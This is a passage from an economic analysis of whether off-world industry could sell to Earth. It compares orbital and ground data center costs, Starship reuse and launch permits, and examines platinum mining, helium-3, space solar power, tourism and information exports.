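Computing in orbit also costs more because failed hardware is not repaired. Forethought assumes that 9% of the computing fails each year, which leaves 62% working after five years. To cover the loss, it adds 38% to the cost of launch and of all hardware except chips, because a ground operator would have to buy the same replacement chips anyway. This is cautious, because the satellites would still deliver about 80% of their original capacity over the five years, so launching a quarter more at the start would make up the difference. Turyshev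 finds a similar penalty of 27% for a loss rate of 10% a year. But nobody knows the true failure rate in orbit. If all 419 failures in Meta's cluster had destroyed a chip, the rate would have been about 17% a year.

Radiators would make up only 2 to 5% of the total cost of computing in orbit if they perform as well as Forethought expects. Those on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, but Forethought expects carbon-fiber panels running at warmer temperatures to shed 175 to 360. Nobody has flown such panels at the necessary scale. With 1990s designs, Forethought estimates an extra cost of $3.5 billion per gigawatt when launch costs $100 per kilogram, which would be enough to cancel the saving over grid power.

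The weight of the satellites matters as much as the launch cost. The radiator figures imply that Forethought's satellites weigh about 44 kilograms per kilowatt in the $250 scenario and 35 in the $100 one. Orbit would match the grid on cost at a launch cost of roughly $75 per kilogram with the heavier satellites and about $150 with the lighter ones.

### Why other estimates differ

Turyshev is more pessimistic about the hardware than Forethought. In his main case, solar panels, batteries and radiators alone weigh 29 kilograms per kilowatt, while Forethought's panels and radiators weigh 11 to 23. His complete satellite weighs 34–59 kilograms per kilowatt. A ground facility costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt to build, excluding chips, so a satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt can match it only if building and launching the satellite costs no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram.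 Launch alone costs about $3,400 per kilogram at list price on a Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket.

The allowance has to cover the satellite as well as the launch. In Forethought's $100 scenario, only about $4.6 billion is left for satellites after chips and launch, or roughly $100 for each kilogram in orbit. A family car costs perhaps $25 per kilogram, and an airliner more than $1,000. Satellites at $100 per kilogram would have to be mass-produced, which is plausible for SpaceX, which launched about 2,500 Starlinks in 2025, but much less so for a newcomer. If building the satellites cost $500 per kilogram instead, the $100 scenario would cost over $50 billion, more than any of the ground scenarios.

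Google's estimate covers fewer costs, leaving out chips and not fully counting buildings on the ground. Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* projects that launch prices will fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s if they keep dropping as they have. At that price, launching and operating a data center in orbit could cost roughly as much as the electricity for one on the ground. The Day After AI's *Google Explores Space-Based AI with 81-Satellite Solar Clusters* gives the ranges behind this as $810–7,500 per kilowatt per year in orbit and $570–3,000 on the ground. If a satellite lasts five years, the orbital range corresponds to 20 to nearly 190 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt. The range is wide because Google used several existing satellites as benchmarks, few of which were designed to carry computers.

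Canales reviewed four independent models in which computing in orbit costs about one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite operator that opposed SpaceX's application, but the range is consistent with Forethought's figures. With Forethought's heavier satellites, orbit would cost one and a half times as much as the grid at a launch cost of about $400 per kilogram, and three times as much at about $1,300. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from different assumptions about launch cost, and some could come from whether the total includes chips. At $250 per kilogram, orbit costs 28% more than the grid with chips and 88% more without them.

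### Starship

The price of launch depends mainly on Starship, SpaceX's large new rocket, which has a booster and an upper stage called the ship. Forethought assumes that the two parts together cost $90 million to build, two-thirds of it for the booster, and that each flight costs another $2 million to $5 million. The cost per kilogram then depends on how many times each part flies.

| Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Cost per kilogram |
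|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $19 |

Fuel and ground operations set a floor of about $13. These are SpaceX's own costs, and it could charge other companies much more.

Orbital data centers need SpaceX to fly both the booster and the ship at least ten times each, as in the third row. Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times, and the record is 33, but they turn back well before reaching orbital speed. A ship returning from orbit has to survive temperatures above 1,400°C and then fly again without an expensive overhaul.

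Starship has made progress since Forethought published its estimates in May 2026. According to The Insider's *SpaceX впервые вернула Starship с орбиты на стартовую башню* (2026), the ship first reached a stable orbit on 28 September. On its next flight it released 26 Starlink satellites, circled Earth 14 times and returned to Texas on 14 November, where mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it. This was the first time SpaceX had recovered a ship. The booster's engines shut down early on the way back, and it blew up over the Gulf. The Insider reports three earlier booster catches and says one of those boosters flew again.

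SpaceX has not yet recovered both parts of Starship in one mission. The ship's heat shield is not fully reusable, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *SpaceX Starship returns to landing pad from orbit* (2026). No ship has flown twice, so there is no evidence yet about the cost of refurbishing one, the most important figure for the third row.

### Forecasts and first satellites

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said early in 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three", or by about 2028 or 2029. In an August post, reproduced in Insider.gr's *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia θα εκτοξευθούν* (2026), he promised to launch the first hardware, a space version of one of Nvidia's large AI computers, in the last quarter of 2027 and to reach "significant scale in 2028". SpaceX's chief operating officer, Gwynne Shotwell, also said the first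 launch would be in 2027, according to Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit* (2026).

Most other forecasts are later. Forethought expects orbit to become competitive within three to five years of May 2026 if Starship stays roughly on schedule. Google thinks its orbital clusters could become feasible around 2035, but only if launch costs fall to about $200 per kilogram. Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos expects space data centers of about a gigawatt in ten or more years. Canales expects SpaceX to launch a pilot fleet at most.

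Musk's forecast would require SpaceX to go from first recovering a ship to routinely reusing ships, and to design and mass-produce a new kind of satellite, in about two years. SpaceX is more cautious with investors, warning that orbital computing is unproven and may never be commercially viable (Via Satellite, 2026). It also plans to spend more than $74 billion on two ground-based computing centers in Texas and Arizona, according to Qazinform's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites* (2026). At Forethought's prices, that would pay for about two gigawatts. It seems unlikely that SpaceX would spend so much on the ground if it were confident that computing in orbit would be cheaper by 2028, although it needs computing power now and cannot yet get it from space.

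Forethought modeled a slow and a fast schedule. On the slow one, SpaceX reaches rapid reuse in mid-2030 and has 18 Starships by 2031, each flying every six days. Their 1,095 flights that year launch about 4 gigawatts of computing, compared with perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centers on the ground by 2030. On the fast schedule, Starship carries Starlinks in 2026, reaches rapid reuse in 2027 and then makes more than 10,000 flights a year, so up to 100 gigawatts is running in orbit by the end of 2030. SpaceX has achieved the first step of the fast schedule. For the next, it would have to refly Starship's upper stages routinely within about a year, and it has not yet flown any of them twice.

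SpaceX's license for its computing network, Starmind, provides little evidence about when the satellites will fly, since the first isn't due until 2033. SpaceX said in its filing to go public that its eventual goal of launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year "will require thousands of launches per year". At the satellite weights Forethought uses, it would take 23,000 to 29,000 launches a year, each carrying 150 tonnes. Even if Starship carried 200 tonnes, 10,000 launches would be enough only if the satellites weighed no more than 20 kilograms per kilowatt. SpaceX therefore seems to be counting on much lighter satellites or a larger rocket. It currently has permission for about 145 Starship launches a year, enough for roughly half a gigawatt.

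Nvidia is designing hardware for the project. On 1 December it announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform for Starmind satellites and possibly other spacecraft (Wall 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

The hardware now in orbit is tiny by comparison. Google launched the first satellite of its Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026, with four of its AI chips and solar panels that produce about a kilowatt. WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that the chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time because of heat, and that the radiators are among the heaviest parts. Google calls the satellite a minimal test and will try the laser links on two more in 2027. The 15-minute limit shows how much heat can limit a small prototype, but it isn't strong evidence against large radiators running at a higher temperature.

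Starcloud, a startup, launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it. Dina reported in August 2026, in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, that investors including Nvidia had valued the company at $2.3 billion. Starcloud's difficulty is getting its hardware into orbit, because SpaceX plans to retire the Falcon 9 in 2028 and later launches are hard to book. According to Forethought, China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites, which have run a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

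### How transformative AI would change the costs

Forethought's estimates all assume no transformative AI. Transformative AI would change nearly every cost on both sides, with some changes favoring orbit and others the ground.

Chips would cost the same in orbit as on the ground. If automated factories made them much cheaper, power and cooling would make up more of the total cost, and orbit could save a larger share of it. The table below keeps Forethought's non-chip costs fixed and compares the grid with the $50 launch scenario.

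| Chip cost per gigawatt | Ground total | Orbit total | Saving in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25.6 billion | $37.6 billion | $30.3 billion | 19% |
| $12.8 billion | $24.8 billion | $17.5 billion | 29% |
| $2.6 billion | $14.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 50% |

Early in a boom, however, chips would probably be scarce. Forethought already expects chip production to limit orbital computing more than launch capacity does by the time Starship is cheap. As long as every chip can be used on the ground, putting some in orbit moves computing without adding any. Shulman's example of a chip that could earn back its price in under two weeks also implies that owners would care much less about saving a third of the cost than about getting each chip running quickly and keeping it running. Being able to repair chips on the ground would then be worth more, and so would any way around a power shortage. Some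 US data centers now wait up to five years for a grid connection, but companies can already avoid that wait by generating their own power, as Musk's AI company xAI did when it opened a site in Memphis in 122 days.

Cheap robot labor would probably help computing on the ground more than computing in orbit at first. Workers build data centers, power lines and solar farms on site, where robots could replace much of the labor, while satellite factories are already easier to automate. Robots would also make satellites cheaper to build. If AI made ground power and satellite panels both five times cheaper, the launch cost at which orbital power breaks even would also fall fivefold, from $250 to $50 per kilogram. Starship launches might cost that little if each vehicle flew 25 times. If both became 20 times cheaper, the break-even launch cost would be $12.50 per kilogram, slightly below Forethought's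 floor for launch costs, so orbital power would also need cheaper fuel or lighter panels to break even.

Robots could also make repairs in orbit. If those repairs removed the whole 38% allowance for failures, the $100 scenario would cost about $2.6 billion less per gigawatt, which would double its saving over the grid. But the robots would need spare parts and a way to reach thousands of separate satellites, so they would suit large stations better than Starmind's design.

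High returns on capital would nearly remove the advantage that buildings on the ground have from lasting longer than satellites. At an interest rate of 5%, paying off a building over 20 years takes 8% of its price each year, and paying off a satellite over five years takes 23%. If money could earn 100% a year elsewhere, the figures would be about 100% and 103%. The high required return that makes an asteroid mine look hopeless is therefore a much weaker objection to an orbital data center, which could start earning soon after launch. Fast growth would still favor ground sites that burn gas, because their operators pay for much of the energy as they use it instead of buying it all at the start.

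The energy needed for launch would slow orbital growth in a very fast boom. A Starship carries about 4,500 tonnes of propellant, including roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane that holds about 14 million kilowatt-hours of energy. With 150 tonnes of cargo, that is 93 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so a satellite weighing 35 to 44 kilograms per kilowatt would need four to six months to generate as much energy as its launch used. Binder's ground-based solar power system would recover the energy used to build it in about ten days. At ordinary growth rates, launch energy is no obstacle, since it is only 7 to 9% of what the satellite produces in five years. But if energy supply on Earth were doubling every month, sending computers to orbit would be a slow way to use that energy until the good sites on the ground ran out.

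The limit on how much heat Earth can take would eventually favor computing in orbit. A computer in orbit sheds its heat into space, so moving computing there would cut the heat it adds to Earth by more than 90%, even counting the heat from launch fuel.

### What orbital computing would mean for the slow view

The evidence mostly supports the view that expansion will stay slow for the rest of this decade. At today's launch prices, computing in orbit would cost more than three times as much as grid-powered computing on the ground, and the largest computers in orbit have only a few AI chips each. Even if Starship flew as often as its current permissions allow, it could launch only half a gigawatt of computing capacity a year. By comparison, Turyshev estimates that US data centers will add 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts of average demand each year until 2028.

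The outlook after 2030 is much less certain. Forethought considers it credible that space could host much or even most of the new computing built in the 2030s. That would be hard to reconcile with the claim that there is little to sell from space. It could happen without transformative AI, but it would require a ship that can fly ten times, satellites that cost about as much per kilogram as ordinary industrial equipment, and failure rates in orbit no worse than on the ground. The expected saving is so small that failing to meet any one of these conditions would eliminate most of it.

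Even 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit might leave the off-world share of world output small. At Forethought's $100 launch cost, it would cost about $700 billion a year. If customers paid roughly that much, the industry would be nearly seven times as large as the most generous estimate of all off-world industry today, but only 0.6% of current world output. Chips made on Earth would account for nearly three-quarters of the cost.

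Transformative AI could change this result more than any of the engineering. If AI did most of the world's work, computing might produce a large part of world output. Moving half of that computing to orbit would then disprove the prediction that nearly all value comes from Earth, if one counts output where the chips run. The change would be smaller than it sounds, because factories on Earth would still build the satellites and nearly all the customers would live there.

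Computing satellites launched from Earth could also never match the planet's largest possible energy supply. If satellites weigh 40 kilograms per kilowatt and last five years, one terawatt would need about 146 Starship launches a day, which an economy several times larger than today's might manage. A petawatt would need 146,000 launches a day and about 8 billion tonnes of satellites a year, around four times the world's current steel production. Long before that point, it would make sense to build the heavy parts from lunar or asteroid material.

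Orbital data centers could make that step much easier. A fleet that launched 100 gigawatts of computing a year would put about 4 million tonnes into low Earth orbit each year. The six-gigawatt lunar seed described earlier requires about 240,000 tonnes in low Earth orbit, which the same fleet could launch in roughly three weeks.

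## What space could sell to people on Earth

An orbital data center can send its product to Earth by laser or radio. Most other proposed space exports are physical goods, which companies would have to bring down and sell for less than goods from mines and factories already on Earth. The premise that space has little to sell is therefore strong for materials but much weaker for information.

### Metals

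Casey Handmer, a physicist who used to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argues that nobody could profitably sell any known space commodity on Earth. In a passage that the blog Isegoria quotes, he estimates that moving a kilogram costs about 10 cents as bulk freight on Earth, about $2,000 to low Earth orbit and $10,000 back down. Few substances are worth more per kilogram than the trip down costs, and his list of them includes diamond, platinum, gold, several illegal drugs and saffron, at $11,000 a kilogram. All of their markets are small enough that a large shipment would push the price down. His figures are old, and Starship could make the trip much cheaper. But even at $100 a kilogram, the return freight would be several times the price of copper.

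Supporters of space mining mostly doubt that selling its products on Earth would pay. Mayer and Alvarez write in *The Case for Mining Resources in Space* (2023) that returning resources to Earth "makes little economic or technical sense". Robert Zubrin, a prominent advocate of settling Mars, conceded in *The Economic Viability of Mars Colonization* (1995) that the planet may lack any "cash material directly exportable to Earth". These writers want space mines to supply fuel and building material for use in space, so that less has to be launched from Earth. Experts who spoke to S&P Global expected copper and iron ore to keep coming from mines on Earth for a long time, but thought platinum might be an exception.

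Platinum now costs just above $1,300 an ounce, or about $42,000 a kilogram (Investing News Network, *2027 Platinum Trends*, 2026). In January it reached a record of about $2,924 an ounce. The World Platinum Investment Council, an industry body, expects mines and recyclers to supply 7.418 million ounces in 2027 (EconoTimes, *WPIC Forecasts a 2027 Platinum Deficit as Investment Demand Rebounds*, 2026). That is about 231 tonnes, worth $9.6 billion at today's price.

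A cargo large enough to matter would lower that price. *A Techno-Economic Analysis of Asteroid Mining* (Hein, Matheson and Fries, 2018) models platinum demand as linear, with each extra kilogram sold per year lowering the price by 50 to 60 cents a kilogram. At that rate, selling 10% more platinum would cut the price by 31 to 38%. The table applies the 50-cent figure to 2027 supply. The last column assumes that mines on Earth cut their output by half a kilogram for every kilogram that arrives from space.

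| Cargo, as a share of annual supply | Value at today's price | Revenue if mines cut nothing | Revenue if mines cut half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (23 tonnes) | $0.96 billion | $0.66 billion | $0.81 billion |
| 15% (35 tonnes) | $1.45 billion | $0.76 billion | $1.11 billion |
| 20% (46 tonnes) | $1.93 billion | $0.71 billion | $1.32 billion |
| 25% (58 tonnes) | $2.41 billion | $0.51 billion | $1.46 billion |

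If the mines don't cut their output, a cargo of 58 tonnes earns less than one of 23 tonnes, because it lowers the price by 79%. This estimate assumes that the price falls in a straight line as supply grows, which is a poor guide to changes that large, and the assumed line may be too steep. In the first half of 2026, investors sold nearly 600,000 ounces of platinum, about a sixth of what mines and recyclers supply in six months, and the price fell 24%, according to Kitco News' *Platinum could outperform gold price as debasement trade regains momentum* (2026). Expectations of higher interest rates caused part of that fall, so the extra metal alone probably lowered the price by less than 24%. Even if the price fell only 1.5% for each 1% of extra supply, a space miner whose rivals didn't cut their output could earn at most about $1.6 billion a year.

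Hein and colleagues conclude that returning platinum to Earth is profitable only if nearly every kilogram from space replaces one mined on Earth. They doubt this would happen, since South African mines, helped by a weak currency, kept producing when prices were at a ten-year low. Today's mines may be less able to withstand low prices. An analyst told Investing News Network that all platinum mines made money in the first half of 2026 but that conditions had since worsened, so a further price drop might close quite a few.

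Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *Will AstroForge Collapse the PGM Market?*, are much more optimistic about the first miners. AstroForge, a startup, plans to hold its spacecraft to metallic asteroids with magnets, vaporize the surface with lasers, refine the metal on the spot and fly it to Earth behind a heat shield. Nachtrieb and Smith expect Earth's more expensive mines to still set the price when the earliest cargoes are sold. In their rough sketch of the whole platinum group, which also includes palladium and rhodium, yearly profit across the industry rises from $2.4 billion to $19.2 billion, then falls to $0.4 billion once asteroid miners compete with each other.

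The optimistic case for asteroid mining depends on a cost of $10 million to $12 million per tonne, compared with $54 million on Earth. That figure is untested because nobody has mined an asteroid. Estimates disagree partly because they assume different ore quality. Nachtrieb and Smith cite concentrations of 100 to 187 parts per million in iron meteorites, against 4 to 10 in good ore on Earth. Hein and colleagues assume only 10. At that concentration, a spacecraft would have to process its own mass in rock every three seconds to pay for itself in about five and a half years.

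Cheap robots would cut costs on Earth as well as in space. Anders Sandberg, who worked on the Mercury plan with Stuart Armstrong, made this point in a reply to Armstrong's post *Solar system colonisation might not be driven by economics*. Matter and energy are thinly spread in space, so collecting them pays only if access is cheap and machines do the work for almost nothing. But the same machines could also meet much of the demand for materials on Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith's cost advantage for asteroid miners would disappear if robots made mining on Earth five times cheaper and left the cost of space missions unchanged, though it would remain if spaceflight became cheaper by the same factor.

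The market for platinum-group metals is small. By one rough estimate, sales total about $24 billion a year, or 0.02% of world output. Bulk metals are a bigger market, but substitutes and poorer ores on Earth would usually be cheaper than imports from space, and Landau-Taylor (2024), in *The Limits to Growth Are Interplanetary*, expects better mining to keep extending the supply.

### Helium-3 and power from orbit

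Laboratories use helium-3, a rare form of helium, for extreme cooling, and it could in principle fuel fusion reactors. The solar wind has left traces of it in lunar soil. Handmer puts the price at about $15,000 a gram and the world market at about $10 million a year, which implies sales of less than a kilogram a year. Demand for cooling quantum computers has probably grown since he wrote. But a miner might have to process 150,000 tonnes of lunar soil for each kilogram, and Handmer expects that doubling the supply would halve the price. Sales in such a small market could not cover the cost of a lunar mine if it ran to billions of dollars.

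Fusion would have to create the demand for helium-3, and Sandberg finds that extremely doubtful. Helium-3 is harder to fuse than the usual fuels, so anyone able to use it could already run reactors on fuels that are abundant on Earth. Handmer says he would reconsider if demand grew a thousandfold. At today's price, that would be a $10 billion market, less than half the size of the platinum-group metals market.

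Electricity already has many buyers. A solar power satellite turns sunlight into electricity and then into radio waves, which an antenna on the ground turns back into electricity. NASA (2024) estimated the lifetime cost of two designs, each delivering about 2 gigawatts for 30 years. One uses a swarm of mirrors to concentrate sunlight, and the other is a large flat array. A copy of NASA's cost table lists 61 cents per kilowatt-hour for the mirrors and $1.59 for the array. Building them would cost about $54,000 and $76,000 per kilowatt, respectively. The same table lists onshore wind in 2050 at $760 per kilowatt, which works out to less than 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, excluding storage.

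Launch makes up more than 70% of the cost of both designs, according to Latitude Media's *NASA there's hope yet for space-based solar*. If launch were free, electricity would still cost up to 18 cents per kilowatt-hour from the mirrors and up to 48 cents from the array. NASA assumed a discount rate of only 3%. If capital could earn 100% a year elsewhere, as it might in a boom, the construction cost of the mirror design alone would add about $6 to each kilowatt-hour.

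A newer study for the British government gives a more optimistic forecast. Small orbital plants would deliver power at 33.5 to 59.5 pence per kilowatt-hour in 2030 and 8.7 to 12.9 pence in 2040, according to pv magazine's *Space-based solar could be competitive by 2040, UK government finds* (2026). The 2040 price would be competitive with nuclear and tidal power. Supporters value the steady supply, which could fill the gaps that wind and ground-based solar leave.

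An orbital data center makes better use of sunlight than a satellite that beams power down to Earth. By Forethought's figures, a data center on the grid costs about 86 cents for each kilowatt-hour of computing, and 58 cents of that pays for chips. An orbital data center needs chips too, so to compete, its other costs have to be below the remaining 27 cents or so, while beamed power has to compete with electricity that usually costs less than 10 cents wholesale. Beaming power would save land, which could matter once panels had covered the deserts. But customers would still turn the power into heat on Earth, so it would do little to raise the limit that heat sets on energy use.

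### Weightless manufacturing and tourism

Fluids in orbit don't settle or circulate as they do on Earth, so some crystals grow more evenly there. Tomas Pueyo, who writes a newsletter on geography and technology, mentions drugs as a promising product, and Sandberg mentions optical fiber. At Handmer's old transport prices, the round trip costs about $12 a gram. That would make a cheap pill unprofitable, but it is a tiny fraction of the price of cancer drugs that sell for tens of thousands of dollars a gram. At $20,000 a gram, 100 kilograms a year would bring in $2 billion.

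Little of that money would go to the orbital factory, because the price of a new drug mainly has to cover research and trials. Orbit may also be useful only once per product, because if chemists learned that a better crystal existed, they would try to grow it on the ground.

Tourists are the only customers who would travel to space for what they buy. Tom Murphy calculates in Do the Math's *2025* (2025) that the International Space Station costs at least $2.8 billion a year to run, or more than $1 million per day for each of its seven occupants. A hotel that cut this cost a hundredfold would still have to charge about $77,000 per guest per week. A million such stays a year would bring in $77 billion, about 0.07% of today's world output. Murphy doubts that many people would want to stay, noting that nobody has built condominiums on Mount Everest. But a much richer population might spend a lot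 on rare experiences, and a robot factory on Earth can't make a substitute for a view of the whole planet.

### Information

Most of what people on Earth buy from space today is information or depends on it, such as television, navigation and internet service from satellites near Earth. People who want to settle Mars also expect it to export ideas. In an interview that Robert Walker quotes, Elon Musk says that transporting Martian ore to Earth would cost more than the ore was worth, and that trade between the planets would be mostly in intellectual property. Zubrin, in his 2024 book, expects inventions to be Mars's most valuable product, according to Cosmic Log's *How startups could blaze a trail for cities on Mars* (2024). According to an article in The Space Review, a settlement would also trade in software, but only after it is fully working.

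Transformative AI weakens this plan, because a few thousand inventive settlers would be competing with millions of AIs on Earth that could work on the same problems without the cost of keeping anyone alive on Mars. Settlers could still sell knowledge of the place where they live. The statistician Cosma Shalizi suggests in *Import Substitution Is a Harsh Mistress* (2021) that a colony on Saturn's moon Titan could export the experience of being there, as science or entertainment. There would be some demand for that, but probably not enough to pay for a city.

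Machines are more likely than settlers to succeed at exporting information. Shulman argued on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, that industry around another star could run experiments, develop designs and search for new entertainment, then send only the results home. This would suit any work that can be split into independent pieces. It would be easier inside the solar system, where signals take minutes or hours to arrive. Once Earth had no room for more computers, its residents could get more research done only elsewhere.

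Whoever paid for the industry would also need a way to collect the returns. Shulman points out that if distant colonists became just another trading partner, everyone at home would benefit and the investors would get no special reward. People would then tend to wait for someone else to pay, although a large government might still find it worthwhile. It is much easier to enforce ownership of a data center in low Earth orbit than of a distant colony.

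### Why a large industry could look small

Suppose people spend $50 of every $100 on things that machines make and the other $50 on housing in good locations, care, status and company. Machines then make everything in the first group a thousand times cheaper. People buy more of it, but nobody wants a thousand times as many shirts or refrigerators, so suppose they buy 32 times as much. They now spend only about $1.60 of every $100 on machine-made things, down from $50, even though they buy 32 times as much.

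This has already happened in American farming. Farms employed about 40% of workers in 1900. They now employ less than 2% and make up about 1% of the economy, although they grow far more food. In Nachtrieb and Smith's sketch, the same effect appears in platinum-group metals. Sales stay at 400 tonnes a year while the price drops from $60 million to $11 million a tonne, so revenue falls from $24 billion to $4.4 billion.

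The outcome depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. If a price falls to 1/n of its old level and the quantity sold rises by a factor of n^ε, where ε is the elasticity of demand, spending changes by a factor of n^(ε−1).

| Elasticity | Quantity after a thousandfold price cut | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | a thirty-second as much |
| 1 | 1,000 times as much | unchanged |
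| 1.5 | 32,000 times as much | 32 times as much |

Computing has often behaved more like the last row than the first. If AI keeps creating new uses for it, orbital computing could bring in a lot of revenue as well as use a lot of power. Ordinary manufactured goods are probably closer to the first row. The less a product can replace the human services people also want, the lower its elasticity is likely to be.

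GDP values output at market prices, so a very large machine economy in space could add very little to it. Suppose off-world industry delivered 6 petawatts, as much power as solar panels covering all of Earth's land would produce. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy would be worth about $2,600 trillion a year, or 23 times today's world output. If abundance cut the price ten thousandfold, the same energy would be worth $260 billion a year, about a fifth of 1% of today's output.

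Economists also adjust GDP for inflation, and the result depends heavily on which prices they use. In the $100 example, machine-made things account for 97% of output at the old prices and less than 2% at the new ones. Statisticians usually update the prices every year, which gradually shrinks the weight of whatever is getting cheaper.

Falling prices support the slow view in one way, by reducing the incentive to keep expanding an export industry. In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, investment in asteroid mines stops as the price of the metal approaches the cost of getting it. An industry that depended on customers on Earth would therefore stop growing once those customers had enough, perhaps long before it was physically large.

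In other respects, the low share reflects only the choice of measure. Six petawatts could run the same number of computers or weapons whatever the electricity cost, and a forecast that value stays on Earth wouldn't reassure someone worried about who controlled that electricity. The forecast may also fail during a boom, because GDP counts new machines as investment. If owners reinvest most of their income, as Binder expects competition to make them do, spending on housing and other people's company can't dominate the economy. Off-world industry's share would be more likely to shrink after growth slowed and people began to consume the proceeds.

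### Industry without customers on Earth

Earth's economy grows without selling anything to other planets, and a space industry that made all its own parts could do the same. The lack of exports is an obstacle mainly at the start, but Shalizi doubts that a colony would get past that stage. Every technology would need redesigning for local conditions, and a small colony would have few buyers to share the cost. Each industry might support only one producer, which would have little competition pushing it to improve, and its goods would be worse than imports for years. Selling raw materials or science to Earth would pay for imports but also keep the colony dependent on them.

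He also rejects an argument from comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is worse at making everything. The principle implies that people and equipment already in space should make whatever they are least bad at, but it isn't a reason to send them there.

Shalizi was writing about settlers, who would have to live with bad goods while they waited. This wouldn't be a hardship for robots, and AI could make the redesign much cheaper, although some of the trial and error would still have to happen on site. His point about comparative advantage still applies with automation, because somebody on Earth has to want a self-supplying industry enough to start it. That person might want later income, computing or a place to live in space. One reply to Armstrong's post gives the example of low-gravity retirement communities, whose customers would move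 to space.

### Going for other reasons

Armstrong's post tentatively argues that people may go into space for exploration, military advantage, tourism, prestige or escape, and that the resulting expansion would be much harder to predict than one driven by profit. Sandberg roughly agrees that the main reasons for settling space would be non-economic. He accepts that there are useful niches such as communications and research, but they are near Earth and wouldn't motivate anyone to settle farther out. He suggests studying the Polynesian islands, whose settlers may have wanted less conflict over resources and distance from neighbors they disliked more than an economic return.

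Apollo is the best modern example of a space program undertaken for reasons other than profit. The Space Studies Institute's *A Space Roadmap* describes it as partly a contest with the Soviet Union and partly a monument to power, with "no thought of economic return". *Are there commercial uses of deep space*, by mjwest, quotes Handmer as saying that he knows of no scheme for human industry in space that could make money, but that governments routinely pay for prestige and for the skills of their aerospace engineers. Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA, said in 2003 that he could think of no purpose smaller than settling the solar system that would justify the difficulty of human spaceflight.

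So far, motives like these have led people to fund visits and small outposts. Apollo cost about $300 billion in today's money by Murphy's estimate, and the United States stopped going to the Moon three years after it won the race. A base that needs supplies every year is vulnerable if its sponsor loses interest. A self-copying seed is much less vulnerable, because its sponsor has to stay interested only until the seed can make its own parts.

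## Permits, treaties and caution

A patient sponsor with enough money for a seed would still need a government's permission to launch it. The argument that law and caution would keep space expansion slow tends to lump together three kinds of rule that have different effects:

- Rules on rockets and satellites delay space projects without slowing the economy on Earth.
- Rules on construction, such as zoning laws and bans on data centers, mostly delay industry on Earth and so make space look better by comparison.
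- Rules on AI delay both, because they put off the boom that would pay for expansion.

Only the rules on rockets and satellites make space slow relative to Earth.

### Launch permits

SpaceX needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly Starship. According to the FAA's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site*, the agency reviews public safety, national security, foreign policy, the operator's insurance and environmental effects. It also has a legal duty to promote commercial launches.

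The FAA's environmental reviews limit how many times Starship can launch from each site per year. Forethought counts 145 allowed launches a year in total, enough to put about half a gigawatt of computing in orbit.

| Site | Launches a year | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starbase, Texas | 25 | In use; the FAA is reviewing a request for 100, then 456 |
| Launch Complex 39A, Florida | 44 | Environmental review finished in January 2026 |
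| Space Launch Complex 37, Florida | 76 | Needs a license change and a further environmental review |

SpaceX can't yet use the largest of these allowances. The first review of Launch Complex 37, in 2025, left out airspace closures, emergency landing areas and flight paths, according to FOX 35's *SpaceX aiming for up to 76 Starship launches a year in Florida*. Even a finished review doesn't guarantee a license (Bergin 2026, *FAA advances approval for up to 44 Starship launches from 39A*).

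The limits don't constrain SpaceX today, because Starship has never flown more than five times in a year, according to Clubic's *Le projet géant d'Elon Musk*. They would matter if orbital computing became widespread. Forethought estimates that the permitted total would have to rise at least 35-fold, to about 5,000 launches a year, before satellites could do a substantial share of the world's computing. Granting SpaceX's whole request for Starbase would raise the total only fourfold, to 576.

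The review of Launch Complex 39A took about 20 months, from May 2024 to 29 January 2026, according to the dates in Florida Media Now's *SpaceX Starship Approved To Launch From Kennedy Space Center* (2026). If every review took that long and quadrupled the launch limit, three in a row would take five years and allow about 9,300 launches a year. SpaceX could save time by applying for several sites at once. The company plans a 12-pad complex in Louisiana and is aiming for more than 10,000 launches a year by 2030, according to Wall's *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year* (2026).

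A 20-month FAA review is a small delay when the world economy doubles every 21 years. If the economy doubled every year, it would more than triple during the review.

Launch permits could delay a large industry sent from Earth far more than a small one that grows by itself. The 12 to 42 tonnes of equipment that might start an industry on the Moon would need at most two Starship flights to low Earth orbit. The 6-gigawatt seed described earlier would need about 1,600 flights, which would take 11 years at 145 launches a year and nearly three years at 576.

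US policy is moving toward faster permits. Two executive orders, in August and December 2025, directed agencies to speed up or drop environmental reviews for launch licenses. In October 2026 the FAA proposed five changes to its licensing rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA reviews plan for up to 456 Starbase launches a year*. A later administration could reverse this policy, and Forethought thinks that raising the launch limit a hundredfold could provoke new political opposition.

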